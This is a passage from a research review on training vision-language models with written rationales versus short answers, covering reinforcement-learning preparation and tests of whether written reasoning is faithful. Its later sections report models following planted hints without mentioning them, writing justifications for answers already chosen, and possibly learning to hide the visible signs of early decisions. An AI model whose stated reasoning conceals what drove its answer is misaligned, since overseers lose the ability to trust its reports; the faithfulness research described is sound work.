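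The MiniGPT-4 result is hard to interpret. After training on 30,000 chains, the model wrote worse chains than before and did no better than a copy trained on none. Zhang and colleagues taught LLaVA-NeXT-8B a new response format with 450 examples, so MiniGPT-4's failure may come from a problem with that model or its training. But LLaVA-NeXT already wrote good chains and had little room to improve.

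The comparison left out the student models most likely to benefit from chains. Hoang and Hasan also trained three other models with chains. On the same questions, Qwen-VL-Chat's chain score rose from 4.28 to 6.47 and LLaVA-CoT's from 1.60 to 3.70, but neither model had a version trained without chains, so the gains could come from the chains or from the rest of the training data. The answers used for comparison were also full sentences that often implied the cause, so removing the chain took away less information than reducing a worked solution to a final answer such as "14" would.

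### Recognising and classifying

For image recognition, training on short answers can work better than training on rationales. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (Zhu, Su and Liu, 2026) compares the two on photographs of aircraft, cars, flowers and pets, where the categories differ in small details. With four training images per category, fine-tuning on labels alone consistently beat fine-tuning on rationales from GPT-4o.

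In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the student for keeping its reasoning within a set range of lengths. The ranges went from 0–20 characters up to 60–80. Accuracy declined on all four sets of photographs as the reasoning grew longer, though even 80 characters is only a sentence.

The researchers conclude that length is the main problem. Another possible cause is that the details separating two car models are hard to describe. A rationale might mention a headlight shape that several models share and still name the correct car. The student would then learn a description that doesn't distinguish between the categories.

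In *SAMChat* (2025), a small study of remote-sensing images (taken from aircraft or satellites), a model trained on rationales gave more than 1.5 times as many military-related answers as one trained without them. However, its precision was 3% lower because it raised more false alarms. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on how serious a missed site is compared with a false alarm.

*Unveiling Chain of Step Reasoning for Vision-Language Models with Fine-grained Rewards* (2025) also compares models trained on the same dataset with its reasoning steps kept or removed. The models trained with the steps did clearly better on reasoning tests.

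### Why the results differ

One reason is that models can learn more from short answers on some tasks than on others. In *Hospitality-VQA*, Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on hotel photographs with only short labels, and its accuracy at counting the visible floors, walls and ceilings rose from 43.9% to 97.1%. The counts in that dataset are heavily skewed, so the model may partly have learned which number is most common, but it clearly learned most of what the test required without rationales. On the engineering questions, short answers added less than a point, because a model can learn little from a conclusion such as "the two effects balance" about how to reach the next one.

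The number of steps also matters. Reasoning helps if the student can do each step more reliably than it can produce the whole answer at once. If the student reads each of the 14 names in the ChartQA food chart with 99% accuracy, and errors are independent, it gets the whole list right 87% of the time. At 95% accuracy per name, that falls to 49%, and answering directly could be better. A question about one word on a sign requires reading only that word in either mode, so a rationale adds text without making the task easier.

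An experiment in *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) fits this account. With extra reinforcement learning and no filter to limit easy questions, the model's reasoning shrank to a nearly fixed phrase of about 10 tokens. Accuracy fell from 71.2% to 68.6% on tests that mainly require perception, and from 56.5% to 44.3% on tests that mainly require reasoning. The change in training may have affected accuracy in other ways, but those effects don't obviously explain why it fell so much more on the reasoning tests.

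A student model's score can understate what it has learned if some of its traces never reach an answer. If a quarter of them don't, the score can't exceed 75%, however good the rest are. Direct answers of a few words almost always finish. Researchers should report how many responses end without an answer, because if repetition is the cause, a developer may be able to fix it without giving up the rationales.

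How the student uses the rationale can also reverse the result, as the rationale's position did in the film-clip experiment in *Efficient Reasoning Distillation*. Including the rationale in the input also helped in that experiment, but less than placing it after the answer. A test that allows only one answering mode could miss such effects, including the gains that Li and colleagues found only with cropping.

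## Rationales as preparation for reinforcement learning

Short answers make weak fine-tuning examples, but reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers needs only a label to check the student's final answer against. Datasets of short answers regained much of their usefulness once models could reason well enough to answer correctly.

Many developers fine-tune the student on rationales first, so that it already tends to write out steps and is more likely to reach the right answer when reinforcement learning begins. Experimental results conflict sharply on whether this helps.

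### Eight attempts at one question

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same question, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward r, for instance 1 if the final answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The program works out how each attempt did relative to the group. This number is the advantage, A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.
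4. Training raises the probability of every token in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it in attempts with a negative one.
5. The updated model attempts the next questions.

To keep the model from changing too fast, the training objective stops improving once a token's probability moves outside a narrow range, often 0.8 to 1.2 times its old value, and most versions also penalise drift from the starting model.

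Suppose eight attempts at the ChartQA food chart give the answers 14, 13, 13, 14, 12, 13, 15 and 13. The two correct attempts, which answer 14, earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes every token of the two correct attempts more likely, including any mistakes in their reasoning, which is also the main weakness of the answer-match filter.

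If all eight attempts end in 13, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. Every advantage is therefore zero, and the model learns nothing about how to answer the question. The same happens when all eight are right.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Groups with a useful signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92.3% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
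| 95% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 33.7% |

This is the main argument for training on rationales first. If that training raises a student's success rate on hard questions from 1% to 10%, about seven times as many groups of eight attempts will contain both right and wrong answers. A variant of GRPO called DAPO discards groups that are all right or all wrong and samples others in their place, which avoids wasted updates but doesn't help with a question the student never solves. Some developers also give a small reward for the correct format. If only some of eight wrong attempts follow the format, the student can then learn the format from them, but not the solution.

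### Learning from pairs of attempts

After training LLaVA-NeXT-8B on both rationales and short answers, Zhang and colleagues used the short answers to check the model's own attempts. The model attempted each question 32 times, and the researchers kept questions that it got right between 25% and 85% of the time. This range excludes questions solved as rarely as the food chart question, which an earlier version of the model got right in only 3 of 32 attempts. The researchers then randomly paired correct attempts with incorrect ones, up to three pairs per question, which gave 64,800 pairs from ChartQA, A-OKVQA and two mathematics datasets.

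They then applied direct preference optimization, which needs no new attempts during training. For an attempt y, let d(y) be the logarithm of its probability under the model in training, minus the same logarithm under the starting model. The loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(0.1 · [d(correct) − d(incorrect)]),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the correct attempt over the incorrect one more than it did at the start.

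The average score on eight tests rose from 74.4 to 75.3 when the model reasoned first, and from 72.8 to 73.0 when it answered directly. ChartQA rose from 83.0 to 84.2 and MathVista from 50.6 to 52.1. The gains are small, but scores also rose by about a point on DocVQA and InfoVQA, which supplied no pairs. A larger set of 80,000 pairs, which other researchers had built to reduce false statements about images, raised the average with reasoning only to 74.6.

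The label identifies which attempt is wrong but not where it goes wrong. Still, in the two examples that Zhang and colleagues print, the trained model's preferences react most strongly to the first mistake. In an attempt at the food chart that calls the lamb bar "Beef", that word gets a very low score. Two examples are too few to show how often this happens. The experiment also had no version without the rationales, so it can't show whether they were good preparation.

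### The case against training on traces first

Chen and colleagues built VLAA-Thinking by having DeepSeek-R1 reason from captions, and found that training on the traces hurt performance. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on different selections of the traces and tested it on six sets of mathematics and logic questions with images.

| Fine-tuning data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8 |
| 25,000 traces | 21.6 |
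| 55,000 traces with moments of self-correction | 21.3 |
| 126,000 traces | 12.7 |

Larger models did no better. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost about half of its score after training on all 126,000 traces.

Reinforcement learning did not reverse the drop in scores caused by training on traces. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 28.8 before any of this training and 32.5 after reinforcement learning alone, but 19.8 when it was trained on 25,000 traces first. The same preparation lowered the score of a version without instruction training by about 5 points. Smaller sets of traces also hurt performance. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, training on 5,000 traces before reinforcement learning lowered results by 13.5% on average, and using 10,000 was hardly any better.

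The rewards during training suggest that preparation helped only at first. The 3B model prepared with 10,000 traces began with an average reward of about 0.20, compared with 0.05 for the unprepared one, but finished at about 0.35, compared with 0.5 for the unprepared one. Chen and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught the students to imitate the appearance of reasoning, including its hesitations and second thoughts, and that this kept them from finding better methods of their own.

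### How much unfinished answers could explain

A more mundane explanation is that the token limit cut off the students' responses. Chen and colleagues stopped every test response at 800 tokens. One trace they print uses roughly 240 words to remove one ball from a picture of four objects, and a hard geometry problem would take far more. In their technical report on Apertus 1.5, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) warn that tight token limits understate the scores of models that reason at length, because responses break off or the scoring program misses the answer.

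Chen and colleagues do not report how many responses failed to finish or had no readable answer, so the size of this effect is unknown. If accuracy on finished responses had stayed the same and all unfinished ones counted as wrong, 32% of responses would have to be unfinished to bring the score from 31.8 to 21.6, and 60% to bring it to 12.7. The 32% figure is quite believable, since about a quarter of the traces on some tests in the Apertus 1.5 fine-tuning experiments never finished, even with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

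Two results suggest that length doesn't fully explain the low scores. The 55,000 traces with self-correction are probably longer than the others, since they include rechecking, but the student trained on them scored 8.6 points higher than the one trained on 126,000 traces without it. Also, a response with no readable answer earned no reward during reinforcement learning, which should have taught the students to finish their responses. Qwen2-VL-7B still ended 12.7 points behind, although 49 training steps may have been too few for it to learn this. The collapse after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the students reasoned worse, and the gap that remained after reinforcement learning is somewhat better evidence.

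### The reply: traces from related models

In December 2025, *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* reported nearly the opposite. Its traces came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which are closely related to the student models and received the images as input. The researchers kept only traces that passed a check, then trained four student models with supervised fine-tuning on about 50,000 traces, with reinforcement learning on about 30,000 questions, or with both in turn. The scores are averages over four tests of visual mathematics.

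| Student | Before training | Traces | GRPO | Traces, then GRPO | DAPO | Traces, then DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3% | 33.0% | 31.4% | 34.7% | 31.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1% | 47.7% | 45.7% | 50.2% | 47.0% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5% | 49.6% | 47.8% | 51.2% | 49.7% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9% | 53.6% | 54.2% | 55.2% | 56.0% | 55.9% |

In this study, training on traces raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 41.5% to 49.6%, whereas Chen and colleagues saw the same model fall by 10 points or more. The two studies' starting scores differ because of the tests, not the model. On MathVista, MathVision and MathVerse, which both studies use, the untrained scores are within two points of each other. On We-Math, the untrained model scored 22.9 in Chen and colleagues' study, which used that test's strict scoring, and 52.6 in this one.

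The benefit of preparation shrinks as the student gets stronger. Before DAPO, it was 7.0 points for the weakest model and −0.1 for the strongest. Before GRPO, it was 3.3 and 1.0, with larger gains for the two models in between. The researchers attribute this to the lack of signal in groups where every attempt fails, which affects weak models most. Another possible reason is that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had less to learn from the traces than the other students did, because it wrote some of them itself. The prepared students also trained on more data, since the 50,000 traces were added to the reinforcement learning without replacing any of it.

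Traces were also efficient when labelled questions were scarce. Fine-tuning on 2,000 of them matched GRPO on 20,000 questions. It may not have taken less effort, though, because another model had to write a rationale for each of the 2,000 examples, and the student went through them ten times. With 10,000 to 20,000 questions, GRPO kept improving while fine-tuning levelled off or declined slightly.

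Both studies found that prepared students finish with lower training rewards. Chen and colleagues' prepared students also did worse on the tests, but those in the later study did as well or better. In that study, the reward of an unprepared Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept rising after its test accuracy had begun to fall, so a higher reward is a poor reason to prefer one recipe. The score after fine-tuning isn't a reliable guide either. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* describes text-only models that scored higher after fine-tuning but ended up worse after reinforcement learning. A developer choosing rationales as preparation therefore has to run both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

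### A thousand text-only traces

In *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the traces need images. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and allowed up to 24,000 tokens per test response, so the token limit should have mattered much less. Each score is an average over five tests and four runs.

| Training | Questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 50.3% |
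| Text-only traces by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1,000 | 48.7% |
| Text-only traces by DeepSeek-R1 | 1,000 | 52.5% |
| Traces for questions with images | 34,000 | 51.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 34,000, with images | 55.1% |
| Traces for questions with images, then reinforcement learning | 34,000 | 51.4% |

Training on the 1,000 text-only traces by DeepSeek-R1 produced higher scores on all five tests than training on 34,000 multimodal ones, though by only 0.8 to 2.0 points. Evidently, a model that can already read images can learn some of what it needs to know about reasoning from text alone. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images, because the two sets use different questions and the student trained on the text-only traces wrote the multimodal ones, which therefore come from DeepSeek-R1 only indirectly. The researchers also picked the best of several saved versions of each student.

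Reinforcement learning alone did best. Training the student on the multimodal traces first lowered the score by 3.7 points, and reducing that training from four passes to one did not solve the problem. The researchers also had to raise the limit on response length during reinforcement learning from 4,000 tokens to 16,000, because a fifth of the responses hit the original limit early on and training became unstable. They tried four other ways of combining the two kinds of training, such as alternating between them or averaging the finished models' parameters. These scored between 53.6% and 54.9%, below the 55.1% for reinforcement learning alone.

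On the hardest questions, the student fine-tuned on the traces often gained more than the one trained by reinforcement learning, a strength that is not visible in the averages. On easy questions, the fine-tuned student did worse than before training. Its responses were more than ten times as long, which may be worthwhile for a difficult proof but not for reading a label.

### Does the source of the traces explain the conflict?

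The student's strength explains part of the disagreement. *The Synergy Dilemma* used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for which *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* also found little or no benefit from preparation. The contradiction is in the results for weaker models. Preparation before GRPO lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's score by 12.7 points in one study and raised it by 4.5 in the other.

A plausible reason is that DeepSeek-R1 worked from captions and wrote in a style foreign to the Qwen students, while the later traces came from models that saw the images and wrote much as the students did. Chen and colleagues made the mismatch worse by filling the sets of 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 examples with the traces that were least predictable to two Qwen models, on the theory that students learn more from harder examples. Every student they prepared for reinforcement learning therefore trained on the traces least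 like its own writing.

The best controlled evidence comes from the two text-only sets in *The Synergy Dilemma*, which contain the same 1,000 questions. Using rationales written by DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini raised the average score by 3.8 points, from below the untrained model to above it. The source of the rationales clearly matters, but this result doesn't show that related models write better ones, since neither writer belongs to the Qwen family. The quality of the reasoning must matter as well as its familiarity to the model being trained.

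*Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* also compares sources directly. Student models' scores on three general tests fell less after training on the Qwen traces than on the multimodal traces from *The Synergy Dilemma*. The researchers describe the second set as coming from a different source, but a Qwen2.5-VL-7B model wrote it after learning DeepSeek-R1's style. If that set counts as foreign, the effect depends on how familiar the text is to the student, not on which model family wrote it. However, the comparison covers only tests that need little reasoning and stops before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

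No one has yet trained separate copies of the same student on two sets of traces for the same questions, one from a caption relay and one from a related vision-language model, and then applied identical reinforcement learning with a generous length limit. Without that experiment, differences in token limits, questions and number of passes could also explain the differing results.

Results on other tasks are consistent with the idea that how well traces prepare a model for reinforcement learning depends on their content. *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL on another project's video traces lowered its scores on all three tests. After reinforcement learning, the model still scored about 5 points lower than one that had not been fine-tuned on the traces, which the developers attribute to poor trace quality.

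By contrast, *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to call a visual tool, read the result and correct itself. On CVBench, a test of visual perception, the model scored 75.34 with reinforcement learning alone, 77.89 with fine-tuning alone and 83.83 with both. A model is unlikely to find a complicated sequence of tool calls by chance, so training it on examples is useful.

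Preparation may also improve reasoning in ways that we can't see from the answer alone. For questions about spatial relations, *Reinforcing Dual-Path Reasoning in Spatial Vision Language Models* (2026) finds that a model without this preparation often chose the right option after reasoning that was false or supported a different option. Preparing the model on a single dataset fixed this for similar questions, but its reasoning sometimes became incoherent on unfamiliar ones.

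### Multimodal traces before text-only reinforcement learning

The Apertus 1.5 developers tested whether the benefit of multimodal traces persists after reinforcement learning without images. They started with two versions of the 8-billion-parameter model from their fine-tuning experiments, one trained on text with traces and the other on text and multimodal data with traces. They then trained each version in separate runs on mathematics, logical puzzles and instruction following. Each run had 200 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight attempts per question, or about 102,000 attempts in all.

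On mathematics, the version with multimodal traces improved more than the text-only one, even though the text-only version began to write much longer reasoning. On logical puzzles, both improved equally, so the multimodal version kept its earlier lead. On instruction following, where the fine-tuning data contained few traces, the two versions ended up about equal. Xu and colleagues conclude that later training on text does not erase what the model learned from the multimodal traces.

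Each of these results comes from a single reinforcement learning run, so another run could change the size of the gaps, and perhaps the order where they are small. All the tests were text-only, so they didn't measure whether the model kept its skill with images. The multimodal version had also trained on about 2.7 times as many tokens, so its lead may come as much from the extra data as from reasoning about images. Both versions had learned from traces, so the runs can't show whether either would have done better or worse after training on short answers alone.

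## Whether the written reasoning follows the image and explains the answer

Accuracy scores don't show whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted. A model can hallucinate, which means stating something the image doesn't support, and still choose the right option. Its reasoning can also describe the image accurately but be unfaithful, which means the model chose its answer for a reason other than the one it wrote.

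### Perception when a model reasons first

*Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 vision-language models on the same questions, once with a prompt to answer immediately and once with a prompt to reason first. Reasoning first helped with mathematics but hurt on several tasks that mostly require looking at the image.

| Task | Average change when the model reasons first |
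|---|---|
| Counting objects | −4.8% |
| Finding the object that a phrase describes | −4.6% |
| Questions that need outside knowledge | −3.3% |
| Science | +2.9% |
| Comparing several images | +4.9% |
| Mathematics | +6.1% |

On logical and algorithmic puzzles, prompting for reasoning tended to help larger models and often hurt smaller ones. The experiment changed only the prompt, so it doesn't show what effect rationales in the training data would have. Some of the drop in performance may also come from models handling the longer format badly, as LLaVA-NeXT-8B did before Zhang and colleagues trained it on 450 examples.

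The drop in counting raises doubts about rationales that count by listing, like the one for the ChartQA food chart. But a chart names each bar, so the list records which bars the model has counted. In a photograph of eleven similar mugs, "mug 7" doesn't identify a particular mug, so the model can easily count one twice.

Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found losses even on charts.

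| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, direct | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, reasoning first | InternVL3.5-4B, direct | InternVL3.5-4B, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 83.44% | 79.23% | 86.25% | 82.33% |
| CLEVR (generated scenes) | 86.25% | 85.71% | 65.50% | 65.17% |
| CV-Bench (varied visual questions) | 70.75% | 66.96% | 61.82% | 59.82% |

The CLEVR differences are smaller than the sampling error, but the others are harder to attribute to it. The researchers also fine-tuned six models on rationales and compared them with models fine-tuned on final answers alone. The models trained on answers, which answered directly, did better in all twelve comparisons, by an average of 3.0 points on ChartQA and 3.4 on CLEVR.

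This ChartQA result is the opposite of what happened with LLaVA-NeXT-8B and Apertus 1.5, which gained 8.5 and 7.4 points from rationales. The newer models may have had less to gain. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 83.44% with direct answering before any of this training, while LLaVA-NeXT-8B reached only 73.7% after training on short answers. Sinha and colleagues also drew half of their ChartQA questions from the machine-written ones, which are simpler and need fewer steps.

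Extra reasoning does little to reduce visual mistakes, even in much stronger models. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but on vision questions it fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%.

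A model gets credit for a question only if it answers four versions of it correctly, four times each. A small loss of reliability therefore lowers the score a lot, so the 3.1-point change on vision is surprisingly small. However, this comparison is between more and less reasoning, and even a little reasoning can make a large difference. Across all the questions, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no reasoning and 44.7% with high effort, and low effort produced 78% of that gain.

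The questions were also written to make models fail, so the 73% may not hold for everyday use. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports a lower share for a different set of visual tasks. Of 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models, 53% involved perception errors, 41% involved facts the image only implies, and 5% involved abstract reasoning.

### Whether the model keeps using the image

A long trace gives a model many chances to look at the image again and correct a mistake. To see whether models do this, Jin and colleagues cut traces into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark expressions of doubt about the image, such as "Let me double-check the image", and about the reasoning. Doubts about the reasoning became more common until the middle of the trace and then declined, while doubts about the image declined steadily from the start.

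The decline alone doesn't prove that anything went wrong, because looking first and calculating later is a sensible way to read a chart. A more worrying result came from a test in which the researchers covered the decisive part of each image with a mosaic, making the questions unanswerable. The models expressed more doubt of both kinds but rarely declined to answer. A rationale can therefore read like a careful check without changing what the model does.

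Training on rationales may make this worse. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of Qwen2.5-VL on four perception benchmarks. The original model did best, models trained only with reinforcement learning came next, and models fine-tuned before reinforcement learning did worst.

Their own benchmark, RH-Bench, has 500 perception questions and 500 reasoning questions. Four 7-billion-parameter models trained only with reinforcement learning averaged 62.0% on perception, while two that were fine-tuned before reinforcement learning averaged 57.5%. But the fine-tuned models also scored about 6 points lower on reasoning, so they may simply have been weaker. Different teams built these models with different data, and the 3-billion-parameter models don't show this pattern.

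Liu and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. A reasoning model gave less weight to the image and more to the instructions than an ordinary model did. The weight on the image fell further as the reasoning got longer. In one example, the model correctly reported a grey wall after reasoning of normal length, but got it wrong when the researchers made it reason for longer.

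Accuracy first rose and then fell as the reasoning got longer, and it generally peaked at shorter lengths for perception questions than for mathematical ones. Leaving the reasoning section empty lowered accuracy on both.

Attention weights are indirect evidence, because a model can give a token a high weight without the token affecting its answer. Sinha and colleagues therefore also replaced the image with a blank one. They supplied the question and part of a written rationale, then compared the probability of the correct answer with and without the real image. Averaged over all positions t in the rationale, the score is

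D = mean_t [log p(answer | image, question, rationale up to t) − log p(answer | blank, question, rationale up to t)].

A score of zero means the blank image made no difference. After ordinary fine-tuning on rationales, the score fell in 15 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. The table shows averages over the six models.

| Test | Before training | After ordinary rationale training | After training with two added terms |
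|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| CLEVR | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| CV-Bench | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.49 |

If the logarithms are natural, blanking a CLEVR image divided the probability of the correct answer by about 1.7 before training and 1.4 afterwards. Sinha and colleagues conclude that training on rationales often makes models rely more on expectations from text. The smaller drop also has a more benign explanation, because the written rationale remains when the image is blanked. Once the rationale has listed 14 foods, a model should be able to answer "14" without the chart. A student that has learned to use its written steps would therefore also lose less probability when the image is blanked. Telling the two explanations apart would require repeating the measurement on students trained only on short answers.

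The last column shows results from modified training that rewards attention to the image throughout the rationale and penalises early certainty about the answer. This training raised average accuracy over ordinary rationale training by 1.0 point on ChartQA, 3.8 on CLEVR and 2.6 on CV-Bench.

The researchers also hid the relevant part of the image in 500 questions that all the trained models had answered correctly. On CLEVR, this lowered confidence in the original answer by 28.05 points for models with ordinary training and 59.85 points for those with the modified training. On ChartQA, the drops were 15.64 and 44.23 points. Confidence after ordinary training therefore stayed fairly high even when the answer could no longer be checked against the image, although the test had no untrained model for comparison.

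### How to test whether reasoning is faithful

Researchers can't read a model's reasons directly, so they change something and check whether the answer and the stated reasons change too. The food chart can illustrate the main methods.

1. Change the image. If someone erases the bar for tea, the list should lose tea and the answer should become 13. A list that still includes tea doesn't come from the chart.
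2. Corrupt a step. Someone removes two foods from the model's written list and lets it continue. An answer of 12 suggests that the model used the list, while an unexplained 14 suggests that the answer came from elsewhere.
3. Plant a hint. Someone adds "I think the answer is 12" to the question. If the model changes its answer to 12, its reasoning should mention the hint.

Each method can give a misleading result. In the second test, a model may answer 14 because it noticed the missing foods and restored them, so a reader has to check for corrections. A model can also copy an answer from the altered text without following its steps. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) replaced misled rationales with sound ones and found that supplying only the answer could help more than supplying the whole sound rationale. An experiment that edits the text therefore has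 to separate the effect of the steps from the effect of any answer they contain.

Much of the work on corrupted reasoning steps concerns text-only models. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) cites research in which many steps were irrelevant to the prediction. For vision-language models, the more detailed results come from tests that change the image or plant hints.

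### Removing an object from the picture

The same paper describes a large test of the first kind. An image-editing model removed one object, such as a backpack, from photographs in A-OKVQA and in SNLI-VE, where the task is to decide whether an image supports a sentence. After automatic checks, 2,841 pairs of images remained from A-OKVQA and 2,466 from SNLI-VE. Eight open models answered questions about both images in each pair and explained their answers.

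For each pair, the researchers measured the shift in answer probabilities as half the sum of the absolute changes. If one option falls from 0.7 to 0.4 and another rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the shift is 0.3. Another model checked whether either explanation mentioned the removed object. Faithful explanations should mention the object more often when its removal causes a large shift. The final score is the correlation between the size of the shift and whether either explanation mentioned the object.

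| Order | A-OKVQA | SNLI-VE |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, then explanation | 0.303 | 0.264 |
| Reasoning, then answer | 0.200 | 0.129 |

All these correlations are weak. Even at 0.303, the shifts and mentions share only about 9% of their variation. Explanations written after the answer did better for all eight models on both datasets, which is surprising because they can't have influenced the answer.

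Noise may account for part of the difference. As a control, the researchers had the editor reproduce 500 images without removing anything and tested Qwen3.5-9B on the results. When the model answered first, this editing shifted the probabilities by 0.035 on average, compared with 0.096 for removing an object. When it reasoned first, the figures were 0.079 and 0.138. Small changes in an image can alter the reasoning text, which can then alter the answer. Shifts unrelated to the removed object weaken the correlation, whether or not the reasoning is faithful.

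In a manual audit of 141 examples, the edit and its description were correct in 87.9%, and the check for a mention was correct in 92.2%. The experiment also varied the prompt, not the training, so it doesn't show that answer-first training records would produce more faithful student models.

### Planting a hint

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) used 100 questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Each question had one version with a cue towards the right answer and one with a cue towards the wrong one. Some cues were in the text, such as a written hint or asterisks around an option. Others were in the image, such as a printed hint or a thicker box around one object.

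The researchers looked at questions that a model answered correctly with the helpful cue and incorrectly with the misleading one. GPT-4.1 then judged whether the reasoning gave the cue as a reason, dismissed it or never mentioned it.

The cue appeared as a reason far more often in the output of models trained with reinforcement learning than in that of the others. The rate was effectively zero for ordinary models and those fine-tuned on reasoning examples. Outputs included visual cues less often than textual ones, and almost never included the thickness of a box or whether an object was on the left or right.

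The result fits the idea that models fine-tuned on rationales learn what an explanation looks like without learning to report what produced their answers. But the models came from different developers and were not matched for comparison. The fine-tuned group contained only LLaVA-CoT and VLM-R1. VLM-R1's developers describe it as "R1-style", which usually means reinforcement learning, so the evidence about rationale training may come from a single model.

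Biases that models pick up in training can also go unmentioned in their written reasoning. When Balasubramanian and colleagues tested models on photographs of birds, the models often acknowledged using the background to tell water birds from land birds. On photographs of celebrities, no model acknowledged using gender to decide whether someone was blond, even though many mentioned the person's gender.

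Sometimes the reasoning supports the correct answer, but the model then gives the one suggested by the cue. A reader can at least tell from this contradiction that something else affected the answer. Such contradictions also occur without a planted hint. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 cases in which a model failed at a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result in its response before giving a different final answer.

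Mentioning a hint is also different from resisting it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the 50 scenes where it had correctly answered questions about polygon colours without a hint. They first put misleading marks on the image, then added a misleading text hint as well.

| Hints | Chose the suggested wrong answer | Chose it without mentioning any hint |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the image | 44 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
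| Marks and text | 49 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

With both hints, the model made more errors but left fewer of them unacknowledged, so counting only unacknowledged errors would make it look much more trustworthy. Most of the acknowledgements were also incomplete, since 35 of the 49 wrong answers came with an explanation that mentioned only the text. The test can't show whether the model noticed the marks and left them out of its explanation, or was influenced by them without being able to describe them.

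Asking the model to be more open did not reduce its errors. On 40 of the scenes, a prompt that asked the model to give its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues reduced the unacknowledged errors from six to none, but the model still chose the suggested wrong answer 39 times, the same as before. On a separate set of 65 recoloured photographs, the error rate rose from 83.1% to 95.4% with the same kind of prompt. The pattern in the table appeared in three of the four models tested on polygons, and the fourth had only 18 usable scenes.

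### Whether supplied answers teach justification

Rationales generated with the answer already given could plausibly teach a student model to produce an answer first and then justify it. The teacher's rationales can themselves be justifications of a known answer, like GPT-4's confident account of the grey cat as a domestic shorthair.

Suppose the teacher writes rationale c with probability q(c | I, Q, A) when it has image I, question Q and answer A. The student receives only the image and the question. A student that fits the data perfectly would write

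p(c | I, Q) = Σ_A P(A | I, Q) · q(c | I, Q, A),

where P(A | I, Q) is the probability of label A for that image and question. A system that first picked an answer with those probabilities and then wrote a case for it would produce exactly the same text. If 60% of such cats have the label "domestic shorthair", the student would argue confidently for that breed 60% of the time and for other breeds the rest of the time, without seeing anything different in the photograph.

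The formula describes only what the student writes, so a student that settles on an answer gradually as it writes could still produce this mixture. When the image determines the answer, as the food chart does, the sum has only one term and the rationale can be a real derivation. The risk is greatest when the label contains information that the image doesn't.

The closest measurement is how early a model settles on an answer. Sinha and colleagues cut rationales off at successive points, added "Therefore the answer is" and recorded the probability of the correct answer. In their example from ChartQA, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the correct answer a high probability before the reasoning began, while the probability rose gradually in the 7-billion-parameter version. A high early probability is consistent with reasoning that justifies an answer already chosen, but it also occurs when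 a question is easy enough to answer without reasoning.

Their results don't show that rationale training consistently causes early commitment. After ordinary rationale training, models' scores for early commitment in their own reasoning rose in nine of twelve cases on ChartQA and CLEVR, but fell for all six models on CV-Bench.

The modified training penalises early commitment directly. For each position t in the first half of the rationale, it adds

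log(1 + π_t / π_end)

to an average, where π_t is the probability of the first answer token at that position and π_end is its probability where the answer begins. If the model is 90% sure at both points, the penalty is log 2, or 0.69. If it is only 9% sure at the earlier point, the penalty is about 0.10. The measured commitment fell, as one would expect when training targets it. This doesn't prove that the answer now depends on the written steps, since a model could learn to delay the visible signs of a decision.

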